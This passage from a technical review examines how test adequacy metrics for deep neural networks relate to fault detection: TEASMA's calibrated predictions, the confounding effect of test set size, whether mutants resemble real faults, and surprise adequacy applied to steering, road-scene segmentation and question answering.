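3. It calculates the score and the FDR of every subset and fits a curve to them. The candidates are a straight line, a quadratic, an exponential and a regression tree, which divides the scores into bands and predicts the average FDR in each.
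4. For a new test set, it calculates the score and reads the predicted FDR off the best curve, along with a 95% prediction interval.

The last step needs no labels, so a team can decide whether a test set is adequate before paying to label it. The first step requires a network that makes some errors on its training data, because otherwise TEASMA would have no faults to work with.

The researchers tried TEASMA with mutation score (MS), DSC, LSC and input distribution coverage (IDC) on eight pairs of datasets and networks. The mutants came from DeepMutation++, so they needed no retraining. The table also gives the rank correlation between FDR and the any-kill mutation score, the share of mutants that at least one input kills.

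| Dataset and network | Training → test accuracy | Fault clusters | Correlation of any-kill MS with FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 96% → 96% | 307 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, Conv-8 | 94% → 85% | 354 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 97% → 89% | 191 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | 94% → 90% | 512 | 0.91 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 94% → 87% | 607 | 0.86 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 97% → 93% | 590 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet152 | 89% → 79% | 718 | 0.53 |
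| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 89% → 77% | 3,118 | 0.45 |

The other scores had more extreme correlations. Class-based MS, which counts the classes of each mutant that a test set kills, had a correlation of at least 0.98 on every network. DSC, LSC and IDC all had correlations of at least 0.99. The average killing score's correlations were all below 0.1. The researchers used the class-based formula for the rest of the study.

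A high rank correlation with FDR doesn't mean that a score can be read as an FDR. A class-based MS of 0.8 corresponded to an FDR of about 0.8 on the Fashion-MNIST network but only about 0.2 on SVHN with VGG16. DSC understated fault detection on the SVHN network with VGG16 and on the CIFAR-100 network, where subsets that found almost all the faults covered less than 40% of the surprise buckets. A team that required 80% coverage everywhere would test some networks far too little and others far more than necessary. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues conclude that none of the four scores can be used directly, which is why TEASMA fits a separate curve for each network.

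TEASMA then checked the curves on random subsets of the test data. It assigned each mispredicted test image to the nearest cluster of training errors, however distant, so it would count a new kind of error as a fault already found in training. It also left out any fault that the full test set could not expose. A subset with an FDR of 1 therefore detects every fault that the full test set detects, but may miss other faults in the network.

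Each cell of the next table gives the root mean square error of the predicted FDR, then the slope of the line relating actual to predicted FDR. A slope of 1.2 means the actual FDR was typically 20% higher than predicted. For LSC, the researchers reported only the slope.

| Dataset and network | MS | DSC | IDC | LSC slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.12 / 1.21 | 0.21 / 1.46 | 0.20 / 1.45 | 3.56 |
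| CIFAR-10, Conv-8 | 0.11 / 1.19 | 0.24 / 1.61 | 0.23 / 1.53 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 0.12 / 1.16 | 0.26 / 1.67 | 0.25 / 1.62 | 1.64 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | 0.09 / 1.23 | 0.06 / 0.93 | 0.15 / 1.48 | 8.09 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.16 / 0.81 | 0.06 / 1.10 | 1.90 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 0.07 / 1.08 | 0.16 / 1.43 | 0.23 / 1.52 | 8.32 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet152 | 0.10 / 1.18 | 0.08 / 0.93 | 0.20 / 1.45 | 1.48 |
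| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 0.09 / 1.21 | 0.10 / 1.23 | 0.15 / 1.41 | 1.48 |

The reported average error was 0.09 for MS, 0.17 for DSC and 0.18 for IDC, although the eight values for DSC average 0.16. For comparison, if the true FDRs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, predicting 0.5 every time would give an error of 0.29. MS had the lowest error on six of the eight networks.

LSC predicted FDR very poorly. Its line had a slope of 8.32, so a predicted FDR of 0.1 corresponds to an actual FDR of about 0.83. The line still had an $R^2$ of 0.94, because $R^2$ measures how closely the points follow the line, not how closely predicted FDR matches actual FDR. The high $R^2$ values reported for the other metrics, at least 0.94 for MS and 0.90 for DSC and IDC, are therefore less informative than the prediction errors.

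Some of the underprediction comes from leaving out faults that the test data can't expose. The MNIST network made about 400 errors on the 10,000 test images. If each error were equally likely to fall in any of the 307 clusters, about 224 clusters would contain at least one. Dividing by 224 instead of 307 raises every FDR by 37%, which would account for most of IDC's slope of 1.45 on that network.

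### What size alone can produce

A larger test set finds more faults, kills more mutants, and reaches more surprise buckets and feature combinations, since adding images can't lower any of these counts. TEASMA's subsets varied widely in size, so the scores might have correlated with FDR even if size were the only link between them. A simple calculation, which is not part of the study, shows how strong this effect can be.

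Suppose each image has a 0.1% chance of exposing any given fault and a 1% chance of landing in any given bucket, and the two events are unrelated. A set of $n$ images then exposes a given fault with probability $1 - 0.999^n$ and fills a given bucket with probability $1 - 0.99^n$. These are also the expected FDR and the expected coverage:

| Images | Expected FDR | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|
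| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 300 | 25.9% | 95.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | almost 100% |

Ranking these sets by coverage also ranks them by FDR, even though an image that fills a new bucket is no more likely than any other to expose a fault. Chance would change the order only slightly. With 300 independent faults, the FDR of different 1,000-image sets would have a standard deviation of about three percentage points, whereas the FDRs of 100-image and 1,000-image sets differ by 54 points.

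Size could also produce the curves that TEASMA fits. In this example, the expected values obey

$$FDR = 1 - (1 - coverage)^r$$

where $r$ is approximately the chance of exposing a fault divided by the chance of filling a bucket, here 0.1. If the two chances are equal, $r$ is 1 and a coverage of 0.8 goes with an FDR of 0.8. If filling a bucket is seven times as likely as exposing a fault, the same coverage goes with an FDR of 0.2. Those are the two FDRs that Abbasishahkoo and colleagues found at an MS of 0.8. Their results could thus arise from mutants that were simply easier to kill on one network than on another, with no connection between killing mutants and finding faults.

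The researchers don't rule this out. They report no predictions based on the number of images alone and no correlations among subsets of the same size. They already had 300 subsets of each size, so both checks would have taken little extra work.

Several of the results fit the size explanation. The average killing score doesn't grow with the number of images, and it is the only score whose correlation disappeared. The mutants may still be related to faults, since random subsets of one dataset differ in little except size, and an average doesn't reflect that difference.

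The any-kill score did worst on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which had the most faults. Subsets large enough to expose most of those faults had probably killed every mutant already, so the score had stopped rising. The class-based score has up to 1,000 times as many items to count on ImageNet and reaches its maximum only with much larger subsets. Its higher correlation may therefore come from continuing to rise as subsets grow rather than from a closer connection to faults.

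The contrast between the two Ottawa studies is stronger evidence. DSC had a correlation of at least 0.99 with fault detection when test set sizes varied, but no significant positive correlation when they were equal. Both studies estimated faults by clustering mispredictions. Their networks, clustering settings and surprise ranges differed, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

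Still, the equal-size experiment may understate how well the metrics predict fault detection. Random samples of the same size from one dataset are much alike, so a metric has little to distinguish them by. Test sets assembled by different teams could differ far more, for example if one team had collected no night images. The experiment also didn't include mutation scores or IDC, so their performance at a fixed size remains unknown.

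MS's lower prediction error suggests that it contains information beyond size. All but one of the networks were less accurate on test images than on training images, so a test subset tends to expose more faults than a training subset of the same size, and predictions based only on size would usually be too low. IDC's predictions were too low on all eight networks, as might be expected from a metric that doesn't depend on the network. Images near a class boundary also kill more mutants, so a harder test subset raises the mutation score along with the FDR, and the predictions stay closer. MS therefore seems able to show when one collection of images is harder than another. A tester with a fixed labelling budget, however, needs to know whether MS can identify the better of two equally large test sets from the same collection, which is a separate question.

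### The same problem in ordinary software

In 2014, Inozemtseva and Holmes measured 31,000 test suites for five Java systems. *Silent Success* (2026) summarises their result as a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault detection after controlling for size. Papadakis and colleagues found something similar for mutation scores and real bugs in 2018. Both studies are reasons not to read much into TEASMA's correlations, since even long-established metrics for ordinary software correlated much less with fault detection once size was controlled for.

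Other studies are more favourable to coverage. Namin and Andrews found that size and coverage both mattered, and *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) notes that they suggested a nonlinear relationship between size, coverage and effectiveness. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) describes the evidence as mixed and cites a 2015 study of real bugs that found a significant correlation.

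The way researchers obtain test suites can also affect the correlations. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* describes research in which pseudo test suites, sampled from an existing suite, gave stronger correlations than the original suites did. TEASMA's random subsets are also pseudo test suites, so their correlations may be too high for the same reason.

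*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the work of Inozemtseva and Papadakis with about 101,000 tests, written by 11 large language models for 318 methods from 17 Java projects. It found little evidence that suite size was a strong confounder. When the code given to the model was correct and the tests were meant to catch later mistakes, coverage and mutation scores were useful for comparing models, even at a fixed suite size. When the code already contained the bug, coverage was unreliable. The 8,268 suites averaged only about 12 tests each, so size probably varied much less than it did in TEASMA. This is a reason to measure the effect of size in each setting instead of assuming that it dominates.

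### Uses of a calibrated prediction

A defender of TEASMA can reply that a prediction can be useful without explaining anything. Suppose a team has 2,000 unlabelled images and TEASMA predicts an FDR of 0.5. The team can sensibly collect more images before it pays for labels, whether the prediction comes from the behaviour of the mutants or only from the number of images. MS's average error of 0.09 is small enough for the team to tell a test set that finds half the faults from one that finds nearly all of them.

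But if the scores predict FDR mainly because they track test set size, a curve of FDR against the number of images would give similar predictions with much less computation. TEASMA took about five times as long with MS as with DSC, and about eight times as long as with IDC. All the experiments would have taken about five months on a single GPU. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues recommend MS for critical systems such as self-driving cars and IDC where speed matters more. Comparing MS with a size-only curve would show how much accuracy the extra computation adds.

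Adequacy scores should predict fault detection clearly better than size does when a test set is repetitive. If a team copies each of 100 photographs ten times, it has 1,000 images but finds no more faults. A prediction based on size would rise, while class-based MS, DSC and IDC would stay the same. These scores might also account for less obvious repetition, such as consecutive video frames. The researchers checked their predictions only on random subsets of standard test data, where such repetition is rare, so they didn't test TEASMA where it should help most.

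Like neuron coverage and IDC, TEASMA has the same gaps as the training data. A pedestrian detector trained only on daylight images has no night scenes in its fault clusters, so a large daylight test set could get a predicted FDR close to 1. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues assume that training and test data have similar distributions. They argue that a severe mismatch would show up as poor accuracy and make an adequacy check unnecessary, but in this example it would show up only if the test set contained night images.

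## Whether mutants behave like real faults

Killing mutants is a useful goal only if the tests that kill them also catch real faults. Researchers have good evidence that they do in ordinary programs. For neural networks, the first direct comparison of mutants with real faults appeared in December 2025. It found that pre-training mutants behave more like real faults than post-training mutants do, although neither kind matches the faults closely.

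### Two assumptions behind mutation testing

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward set out the two assumptions behind mutation testing in 1978. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that programmers usually write nearly correct code, so small edits resemble their mistakes. The second, the coupling effect, is that tests that catch small faults should also catch most larger ones. Ahmed and colleagues cite several studies that support the coupling effect in ordinary software. One of these, a 2021 study at Google, found that tests written to kill mutants also detected real bugs.

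Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, argue that neither assumption carries over directly to learned systems. A person writes the training script, but an optimisation procedure produces the network. They compare training to test-driven development, in which a programmer writes the tests first and revises the program until it passes. The training data correspond to the tests, the training algorithm to the programmer, and the trained network to the program.

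An operator that mislabels training images therefore changes the tests, not the program, so Panichella and Liem don't count it as mutation in the usual sense. Only post-training operators clearly change the program. But some of these changes are unrealistic, because a training algorithm follows fixed rules and will never duplicate a layer or replace an activation function.

It is also unclear what counts as a nearly correct network. Developers don't want a perfect fit to the training data, since this usually means that the network has memorised the data, and even perfect accuracy on test data doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. The coupling effect relies on a distinction between simple and complex faults, which is just as hard to draw. Retraining on the same data can change a network considerably without introducing any fault, while the effect of altering one neuron depends on which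 neuron it is. Some serious mistakes are not small edits. A biased dataset, for example, can lead to discriminatory decisions even if no single record in it looks wrong.

The paper is a conceptual critique without experiments, and its objection to data operators depends on the comparison with test-driven development. A team that mislabels some of its training images has made a real mistake, whatever the corresponding operator should be called, and can reasonably ask whether its separate test set would reveal that mistake. The doubt about coupling is more serious because only experiments can resolve it.

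Ma and colleagues had answered part of this criticism in 2018, when they wrote that DeepMutation's operators, both pre-training and post-training, were meant to measure the quality of test data and not to simulate human faults. To support this use, they compared test sets drawn evenly from all classes with sets of the same size drawn mostly from one class. The even sets had higher mutation scores in every comparison. However, DeepMutation's class-based score favours sets with many images of every class.

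This defence makes the competent programmer hypothesis unnecessary, but it still depends on some form of coupling. If tests that kill artificial mutants don't also catch faults that matter, a high mutation score is no reason to trust the tests. Ma and colleagues left the comparison with human faults to future work.

### The supply of real faults

To measure coupling, researchers need pairs of faulty and corrected training programs that they can still run. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, examined five public collections containing 490 faults. Most of the faults they went on to analyse came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other for help, and the rest from the code-sharing site GitHub. They excluded 185 entries, many of which had missing sources or contained no actual deep learning bug. They then checked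 the other 305 against four conditions:

- The faulty code matches the code in the original report.
- The correction matches the one in the report.
- The training data match those in the report.
- The training data are realistic.

Only 47 faults, or 15.4%, met all four conditions. In one case, a developer's digit classifier was 10% accurate because of a typo, and correcting the typo raised its accuracy to 95%. The corrected version in the collection also changed two activation functions and the batch size. In another case, the original network learned from a table of chemical toxicity data. The collection's version replaced this table with the target values printed in the question, arranged in eight columns, so the network had an entirely different task.

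Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to run 90 faults, including some that failed the training data conditions but concerned only the shape of the data, not its content. They reproduced 49, of which 46 behaved consistently over 20 runs.

They also compared all 305 faults with DeepCrime's operators, which could fully recreate only 62 (20%). Much of the shortfall comes from two collections, one of data-shape faults, which DeepCrime was not designed to imitate, and one of programs written for a framework it doesn't support. Without these two, the share rises to 43%. DeepCrime also makes only one change at a time, whereas 38% of the faults combine several mistakes.

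Because so few real faults are usable, researchers often rely on mutants. For example, *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) compares debugging tools on nine real faults and a set of DeepCrime mutants. If the mutants behave differently from real faults, such a comparison could favour the wrong tool.

### How the realism study worked

Ahmed and colleagues selected 86 of the 221 faults in four collections. They kept only faults that did more than crash the program, and only from classification programs that came with test data and ran in a common software environment. Three of the collections, DeepFD, DeepLocalize and defect4ML, contain mistakes in training programs. The fourth, CleanML, contains datasets with problems such as duplicates, outliers and missing values.

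CleanML has no definitive corrected datasets, so Jahangirova and colleagues had excluded it. Ahmed and colleagues applied every relevant cleaning method to each dataset, trained a small network on each cleaned version, and treated the best-performing version as correct. DeepFD supplied 25 of the 86 faults, although the earlier audit had found that only two faults in that collection met all four of the audit's conditions.

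The collections also overlap. For instance, a fault in a 16-layer network with 979 training examples appears in three of them. The study therefore has fewer than 86 independent cases, which makes its p-values somewhat too small.

For each fault, the team trained the correct network, the faulty network and every DeepCrime mutant five times each. The median number of DeepCrime mutants per fault was 153. The team also used DeepMutation++ to alter copies of the correct networks, once with its default settings and once with a range of settings that changed between 1% and 100% of the weights or neurons. The median number of mutants per fault was 30 with the default settings and 16 with the wider range. The team left out MuFF, the newer post-training tool by Kim and colleagues, because it had only two operators and had not yet been peer reviewed.

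The comparison starts with the killing probability of each test input. This is the share of trained pairs in which the correct network classifies the input correctly and its altered counterpart doesn't:

$$KP_X(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\,o_i(t) = y \ \text{and}\ x_i(t) \neq y\,\big]$$

Here $o_i$ is a correct network, $x_i$ is the mutant or faulty network paired with it, $y$ is the right label, and the bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Two measures then compare the killing probabilities for a mutant $M$ with those for a real fault $F$:

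$$\text{Coupling} = \frac{\sum_t \min(KP_M(t), KP_F(t))}{\sum_t KP_M(t)}, \qquad \text{Overlap} = \frac{\sum_t \min(KP_M(t), KP_F(t))}{\sum_t \max(KP_M(t), KP_F(t))}$$

Suppose a tester trains ten pairs of networks and has three test images:

| Image | Mutant | Fault | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
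| Total | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

Coupling is 1.2/1.4, or 0.86, and overlap is 1.2/2.1, or 0.57. Image C often reveals the fault but never kills the mutant, so it lowers overlap without affecting coupling.

Ahmed and colleagues describe coupling, somewhat inaccurately, as the probability that an input that kills the mutant also detects the fault. If the mutant and the faulty network fail independently, that probability is (1.0 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6)/1.4, or 0.74. Coupling is higher because it counts an input fully whenever the input is at least as likely to detect the fault as to kill the mutant, even if both probabilities are well below 1.

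### Faults that break everything

Coupling has a larger problem with severe faults. Suppose a fault makes the network fail on every input that the correct version gets right. The fault's killing probability is then at least as high as any mutant's on every input. Every mutant that at least one input kills therefore has a coupling of exactly 1 and would look perfectly realistic, even if it fails on only a single ambiguous digit.

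Overlap corrects this. If the fault in the example had a killing probability of 1 for all three images, coupling would rise to 1 but overlap would fall to 1.4/3, or 0.47. A milder mutant with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0 would also have a coupling of 1, but an overlap of only 0.03. In the study, several real faults had high coupling and low overlap, particularly with post-training mutants.

But for a fault this severe, overlap only measures how much damage the mutant does. A mutant that also fails on every input has an overlap of 1, even if the real fault is a bad learning rate and the mutant has the wrong loss function. Overlap therefore prevents mild mutants from getting undeserved credit, but it can't show that a mutant and a fault have the same cause.

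### The results

The table shows how often pre-training mutants had the highest median score, compared with both post-training settings.

| Collection | Faults | Highest coupling | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanML | 19 | 15 (79%) | 14 (74%) |
| DeepFD | 25 | 15 (60%) | 20 (80%) |
| DeepLocalize | 18 | 8 (44%) | 13 (72%) |
| defect4ML | 24 | 18 (75%) | 17 (71%) |
| All | 86 | 56 (65%) | 64 (74%) |

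Pre-training mutants led overall, but on DeepLocalize one of the two post-training settings had the highest coupling for 10 of the 18 faults. The counts are also slightly biased towards pre-training mutants because Ahmed and colleagues counted every tie in their favour. At least four ties were apparently at zero, on networks so accurate that there was almost nothing to compare.

The statistical tests don't depend on this rule. They rank the faults by how far apart the two approaches' medians are. The effect size $r$ is the share of the total rank that favours pre-training mutants minus the share that favours post-training ones. For coupling, $r$ was 0.758 against the default post-training settings and 0.467 against the wider range, where about 73% of the total rank favoured pre-training mutants. For overlap, $r$ was 0.845 and 0.623 against the same two settings. All four differences had p-values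 below 0.001, and the two post-training settings didn't differ significantly from each other.

The difference between pre-training and post-training operators was less clear when they were compared individually. Most pre-training operators had a median coupling above 0.50, and the best reached about 0.60. The best post-training operator, which blocks neurons, reached about 0.50, and those that add, remove or duplicate layers did worst. Median overlap ranged from about 0.15 to 0.25 for pre-training operators. The best post-training operator on this measure, which reverses the sign of a neuron's activation, reached 0.17 to 0.18, above the weakest pre-training operator. An overlap of 0.25 is low, so even the more realistic mutants mostly fail on different inputs from the real faults, or with quite different probabilities.

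Results were weakest for the data faults in CleanML, where overlap stayed below 0.4. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that existing operators poorly imitate problems such as duplicates and outliers.

### How much of the advantage is realism

Part of the gap in overlap may come from DeepMutation++'s filter, which discards mutants whose accuracy is below 90% of the original network's. Suppose the original gets every test image right and a real fault makes it fail on 60% of them. A mutant that passes the filter on the same images can fail on at most 10%, so its overlap with the fault can't exceed 10/60, or 0.17. DeepCrime excludes mutants that have no detectable effect or are trivially easy to kill, but it doesn't apply this accuracy limit, so its mutants can overlap much more with a severe fault. Post-training mutants might also overlap more with real faults if the filter were looser.

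The filter explains the gap in coupling less easily, because mild mutants have an advantage on that measure, but retraining might explain it. If each training run independently has a 50% chance of classifying an ambiguous digit correctly, there is a 25% chance that the original network gets it right and a retrained one gets it wrong, whether the retrained network has a real fault, a planted fault or none. The digit therefore has the same expected killing probability for a pre-training mutant as for the real fault, and it counts as evidence that the mutant is realistic. A post-training mutant is a modified copy of the original network, so it doesn't gain from this effect.

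Ahmed and colleagues fixed the random seeds, which should reduce this chance variation, but a change to the data or settings can still send training in a different direction. The study doesn't include a control group of fault-free retrained networks, which would have shown how much coupling and overlap arise by chance.

The operator rankings give some reason to suspect that retraining noise can produce high scores for operators that change very little. In DeepCrime's original evaluation, removing the validation data and changing the dropout rate had no detectable effect on any system. In the realism study, removing the validation data was among the top operators for coupling, and changing the dropout rate had the highest median overlap. However, these operators may have done more damage to the networks in the realism study, and the dropout operator applied to only 30 of the faults.

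The study is good evidence that DeepCrime's mutants resemble these faults more than DeepMutation++'s do. It is weaker evidence that the resemblance is closer because DeepCrime plants the fault before training, since the two tools also differ in how they filter mutants and whether they retrain them.

### Choosing operators by resistance and realism

Pre-training mutants are expensive, so a tester would like to make only the useful ones. Ahmed, Dapaah and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, propose choosing operator settings by two scores. Realism is the overlap measure from the earlier study. Resistance measures how hard a mutant is to kill, and whether the inputs that kill it also kill most other mutants:

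$$\text{Resistance}(m) = (1 - S_m)\left(1 - \frac{\sum_t KP_m(t)\, C_t}{\sum_t KP_m(t)}\right)$$

$S_m$ is the probability that an input kills mutant $m$, averaged over all the test inputs, and $C_t$ is the probability that input $t$ kills a mutant, averaged over all the mutants. A mutant that no input kills gets a score of zero.

Suppose there are only two mutants. Three images kill the first with probabilities of 1.0, 0.4 and 0, and the second with probabilities of 1.0, 0 and 0. The values of $C_t$ for the images are then 1.0, 0.2 and 0. The first mutant has an $S_m$ of 0.47 and a resistance of 0.53 × (1 − 1.08/1.4), or 0.12. The second is harder to kill on average, but its resistance is zero because the only image that kills it always kills both mutants.

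Ahmed, Dapaah and colleagues calculated both scores for mutants based on CleanML, DeepFD and DeepLocalize. Median realism was again low, typically between 0.15 and 0.30, and resistant mutants were not consistently realistic. The researchers grouped similar settings into 123 families, for example by combining mutants that differed only in which layer the operator changed. They kept the 51 families in which more than a quarter of the mutants were at or above the median on both scores.

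They then tested this selection on defect4ML, which they had held back. It reduced the number of mutants by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194. The share of mutants high on both scores rose from 22.1% to 26.6%, and median resistance and realism barely changed.

Most of that saving doesn't require the framework, because discarding 55.6% of the mutants at random would also leave the medians about the same. The benefit of the selection is the increase of 4.5 percentage points, although the number of mutants high on both scores fell from about 1,090 to about 580. The held-back collection, defect4ML, was not fully independent because it shares some faults with the others.

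The selection also dropped the operators that change the number of training epochs and disable batches, although both had ranked among the best for overlap in the 2025 study. A tester who mainly wants realistic mutants might therefore prefer the earlier rankings. Ahmed, Dapaah and colleagues didn't check whether the smaller set of mutants ranks test sets in the same order as the full set, which is what matters for judging test adequacy.

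### Two meanings of "fault"

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues predicted fault detection with an average error of 0.09 in TEASMA, even though they used DeepMutation++, the tool with the less realistic mutants. This is consistent with the realism study by Ahmed and colleagues because the two groups define a fault differently. Ahmed and colleagues define it as a mistake in the training program or data, such as a badly chosen learning rate, while Abbasishahkoo and colleagues define it as a cluster of similar inputs that the trained network gets wrong.

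A network can have many such clusters even if nobody made a mistake in building it, and one badly chosen learning rate could create hundreds of them by causing errors in every class.

Post-training mutants may suit TEASMA's definition better than the other definition. The images most likely to kill them lie near the boundaries between classes, where the original network also tends to make mistakes. A test set that kills many mutants may therefore contain many kinds of difficult image, even if the mutants don't resemble human mistakes. TEASMA's experiments didn't test this explanation, and differences in test set size could also account for much of the correlation.

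A mutant can also predict fault detection without imitating the fault. Suppose a mutant fails only on blurred 4s, and the original network's errors form one cluster of slanted 7s. A comparison of individual inputs would find no overlap. But a large random test set is more likely than a small one to contain both kinds of image, so across test sets of different sizes, those that kill the mutant would be more likely to find the cluster.

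The right kind of mutant therefore depends on the task. TEASMA's results are relevant to a team measuring how many of a finished network's weak spots its test set reaches. They don't show that the same test set would reveal mislabelled training data or a badly chosen loss function. On current evidence, pre-training mutants are better for testing that, and for evaluating tools that diagnose faulty training programs.

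## Use in driving systems, language models and industry

Most experiments on these metrics use small image classifiers, and Guo and colleagues list generalisation to other tasks and models as an open challenge. Researchers have also applied surprise scores to networks that steer cars, label road scenes and process text. The scores tracked errors fairly well on road scenes and in most text classification, but gave inconsistent results on question answering. Large language models are even harder to test this way, because their outputs have no fixed set of classes and few testers can see their training data.

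### Predicting steering angles

DSA can't be used for steering angles because they have no classes. LSA and MDSA still work if the tester treats the traces of all the training images as one group. Kim and colleagues tested LSA and MDSA on two steering networks, Dave-2 and Chauffeur, using road images from a competition run by the online school Udacity.

The experiment began with 5,614 ordinary test images. It added 2,100 images with black rectangles or changed lighting for Dave-2, and 3,000 images with random rotation, blur and similar changes for Chauffeur. The table shows the coverage percentages before and after adding these images. MDSC is surprise coverage computed from MDSA.

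| Network | LSC | MDSC | NC | KMNC | NBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2 | 38.8 → 61.0 | 45.2 → 73.5 | 79.6 → 83.5 | 36.2 → 42.3 | 1.8 → 10.1 |
| Chauffeur | 47.2 → 55.8 | 49.5 → 57.7 | 27.2 → 28.1 | 51.8 → 58.5 | 31.2 → 46.6 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that surprise coverage is more sensitive to added inputs than the older criteria. This is true for Dave-2, but on Chauffeur, neuron boundary coverage rose by almost twice as much as surprise coverage. As with the classifiers, they did not run a control that added the same number of ordinary images.

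These figures don't show whether surprise predicts steering errors. For classifiers, Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on inputs ranked by surprise. For the steering networks, they looked at images with low, medium and high surprise and found the more surprising ones harder to recognise. A network may still produce the right steering angle for an image that a person finds hard to recognise.

Steering error was measured when Dave-2 was retrained on 100 altered images at a time. The table gives the mean squared error (the average squared difference between the predicted and true steering angles), with LSA as the surprise score.

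| Images used for retraining | One rectangle | Several rectangles | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 0.129 | 0.249 |
| 100 from the lowest quarter of the range | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| 100 from the full range | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

Sampling from the full range of surprise gave the lowest error for all three kinds of image, with both LSA and MDSA. This result was more consistent than the one for the classifiers. But most of the benefit came from retraining on altered images, regardless of how surprising they were, since sampling from only the least surprising quarter of the range gave 80% to 96% of the full range's error reduction.

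### Labelling road scenes at Hyundai

In the study with Hyundai, Kim and colleagues tested whether a team could cut labelling costs by leaving the least surprising images unlabelled and assuming that the network had handled them correctly. The company's network labels every pixel, so a person has to colour in each object to create the correct answer. The researchers estimated from Google Cloud's published prices that labelling one second of video would cost roughly $300 to $600.

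The network classifies a grid of 64 by 42 points and then enlarges the scores to 512 by 336 pixels, so most pixels have no trace of their own. To give every pixel a trace, the team enlarged the last hidden layer's features. To keep the computation manageable, they built the surprise model for each class from 10,000 sampled traces. For a new image, they sampled 1,000 pixels from each predicted class and averaged their surprise.

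They compared surprise with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area that the two regions cover. If both regions have 100 pixels and 80 of these overlap, IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. A useful surprise score should have a strong negative rank correlation with IoU:

| Class | LSA | MDSA |
|---|---|---|
| Road surface | −0.72 | −0.72 |
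| Vehicles | −0.64 | −0.56 |
| Road markings | −0.59 | −0.61 |
| Lanes | −0.50 | −0.46 |
| Areas outside the road | −0.21 | −0.22 |

The last class combines everything beyond the road, so the team expected its results to be noisy. MDSA did about as well as LSA and was over 200 times as fast, processing about 55,000 pixels per second compared with 249.

The team then simulated skipping the images with the lowest MDSA. When they skipped half of the test images, fewer than 5% of those had an IoU below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markings. When they skipped 40%, the average IoU for vehicles in those images was about 0.9. Treating them as perfect would overstate the average vehicle IoU over the whole test set by only about 0.04.

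That is accurate enough for tracking overall performance during development, but less reassuring as a safety check. If 5% of 1,000 skipped images are serious failures, the team would miss 50 failures, all on scenes with low surprise. Kim and colleagues don't report how many failures the team would have missed by skipping images at random. They also don't compare surprise with the network's softmax probabilities, which usually identify a classifier's errors better than surprise does.

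Surprise also helped show what kind of data to collect. The most surprising images tended to contain complex shadows, several vehicles or strong headlights at night, while the least surprising mostly showed empty road.

Its value for retraining was less clear. The team trained a network on 16,750 images from a second, larger collection, then retrained it with extra images of high, low or random surprise. The IoU for vehicle bodies was 0.383 before retraining, and the table shows the results afterwards.

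| Images added | High surprise | Low surprise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,675 | 0.433 | 0.431 | 0.425 |
| 3,375 | 0.425 | 0.440 | 0.427 |
| 5,025 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.442 |

Kim and colleagues cautiously suggest that surprising images help most when a team can add only a few, but each figure comes from a single training run. Doubling the number of high-surprise images lowered IoU by 0.008, about as much as the largest difference in the first row, so the first-row difference could easily be noise.

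### Text classification and question answering

Sentences vary in length, but surprise scores need activation traces of equal length. In *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Question Answering*, Kim and Yoo (2020) used the simplest fix, averaging the activations over all the words in a passage. They tested BiDAF, a network that answers a question by selecting a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. They recorded traces for 87,599 training questions and ranked 10,570 test questions by surprise.

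The layer they used has four sections, which combine the paragraph and the question in different ways. The table gives the percentage of questions that BiDAF answered exactly right among the 100 most surprising, and the average percentage for 20 random sets of 100.

| Score | Most surprising | Random |
|---|---|---|
| MDSA, all sections | 27.0 | 44.6 |
| LSA, all sections | 31.0 | 45.4 |
| LSA, section 1 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
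| LSA, section 2 | 30.0 | 46.0 |
| LSA, section 3 | 38.0 | 42.2 |
| LSA, section 4 | 30.0 | 45.0 |

A tester who checked 100 answers selected with MDSA would find 73 wrong ones, compared with about 55 if the answers were selected at random. Kim and Yoo conclude that all six scores select difficult questions effectively, but section 1 made no real difference. The four-point gap for section 3 could also be due to chance, because the standard error for 100 questions is about five points.

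Over the whole test set, LSA was only weakly related to whether BiDAF answered correctly. It averaged −152.8 for questions that BiDAF got wrong and −158.4 for those it got right, with a standard deviation of about 24 in both groups. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a wrongly answered question would have a higher LSA than a correctly answered one only about 57% of the time. The difference is highly statistically significant, but mainly because there were so many questions.

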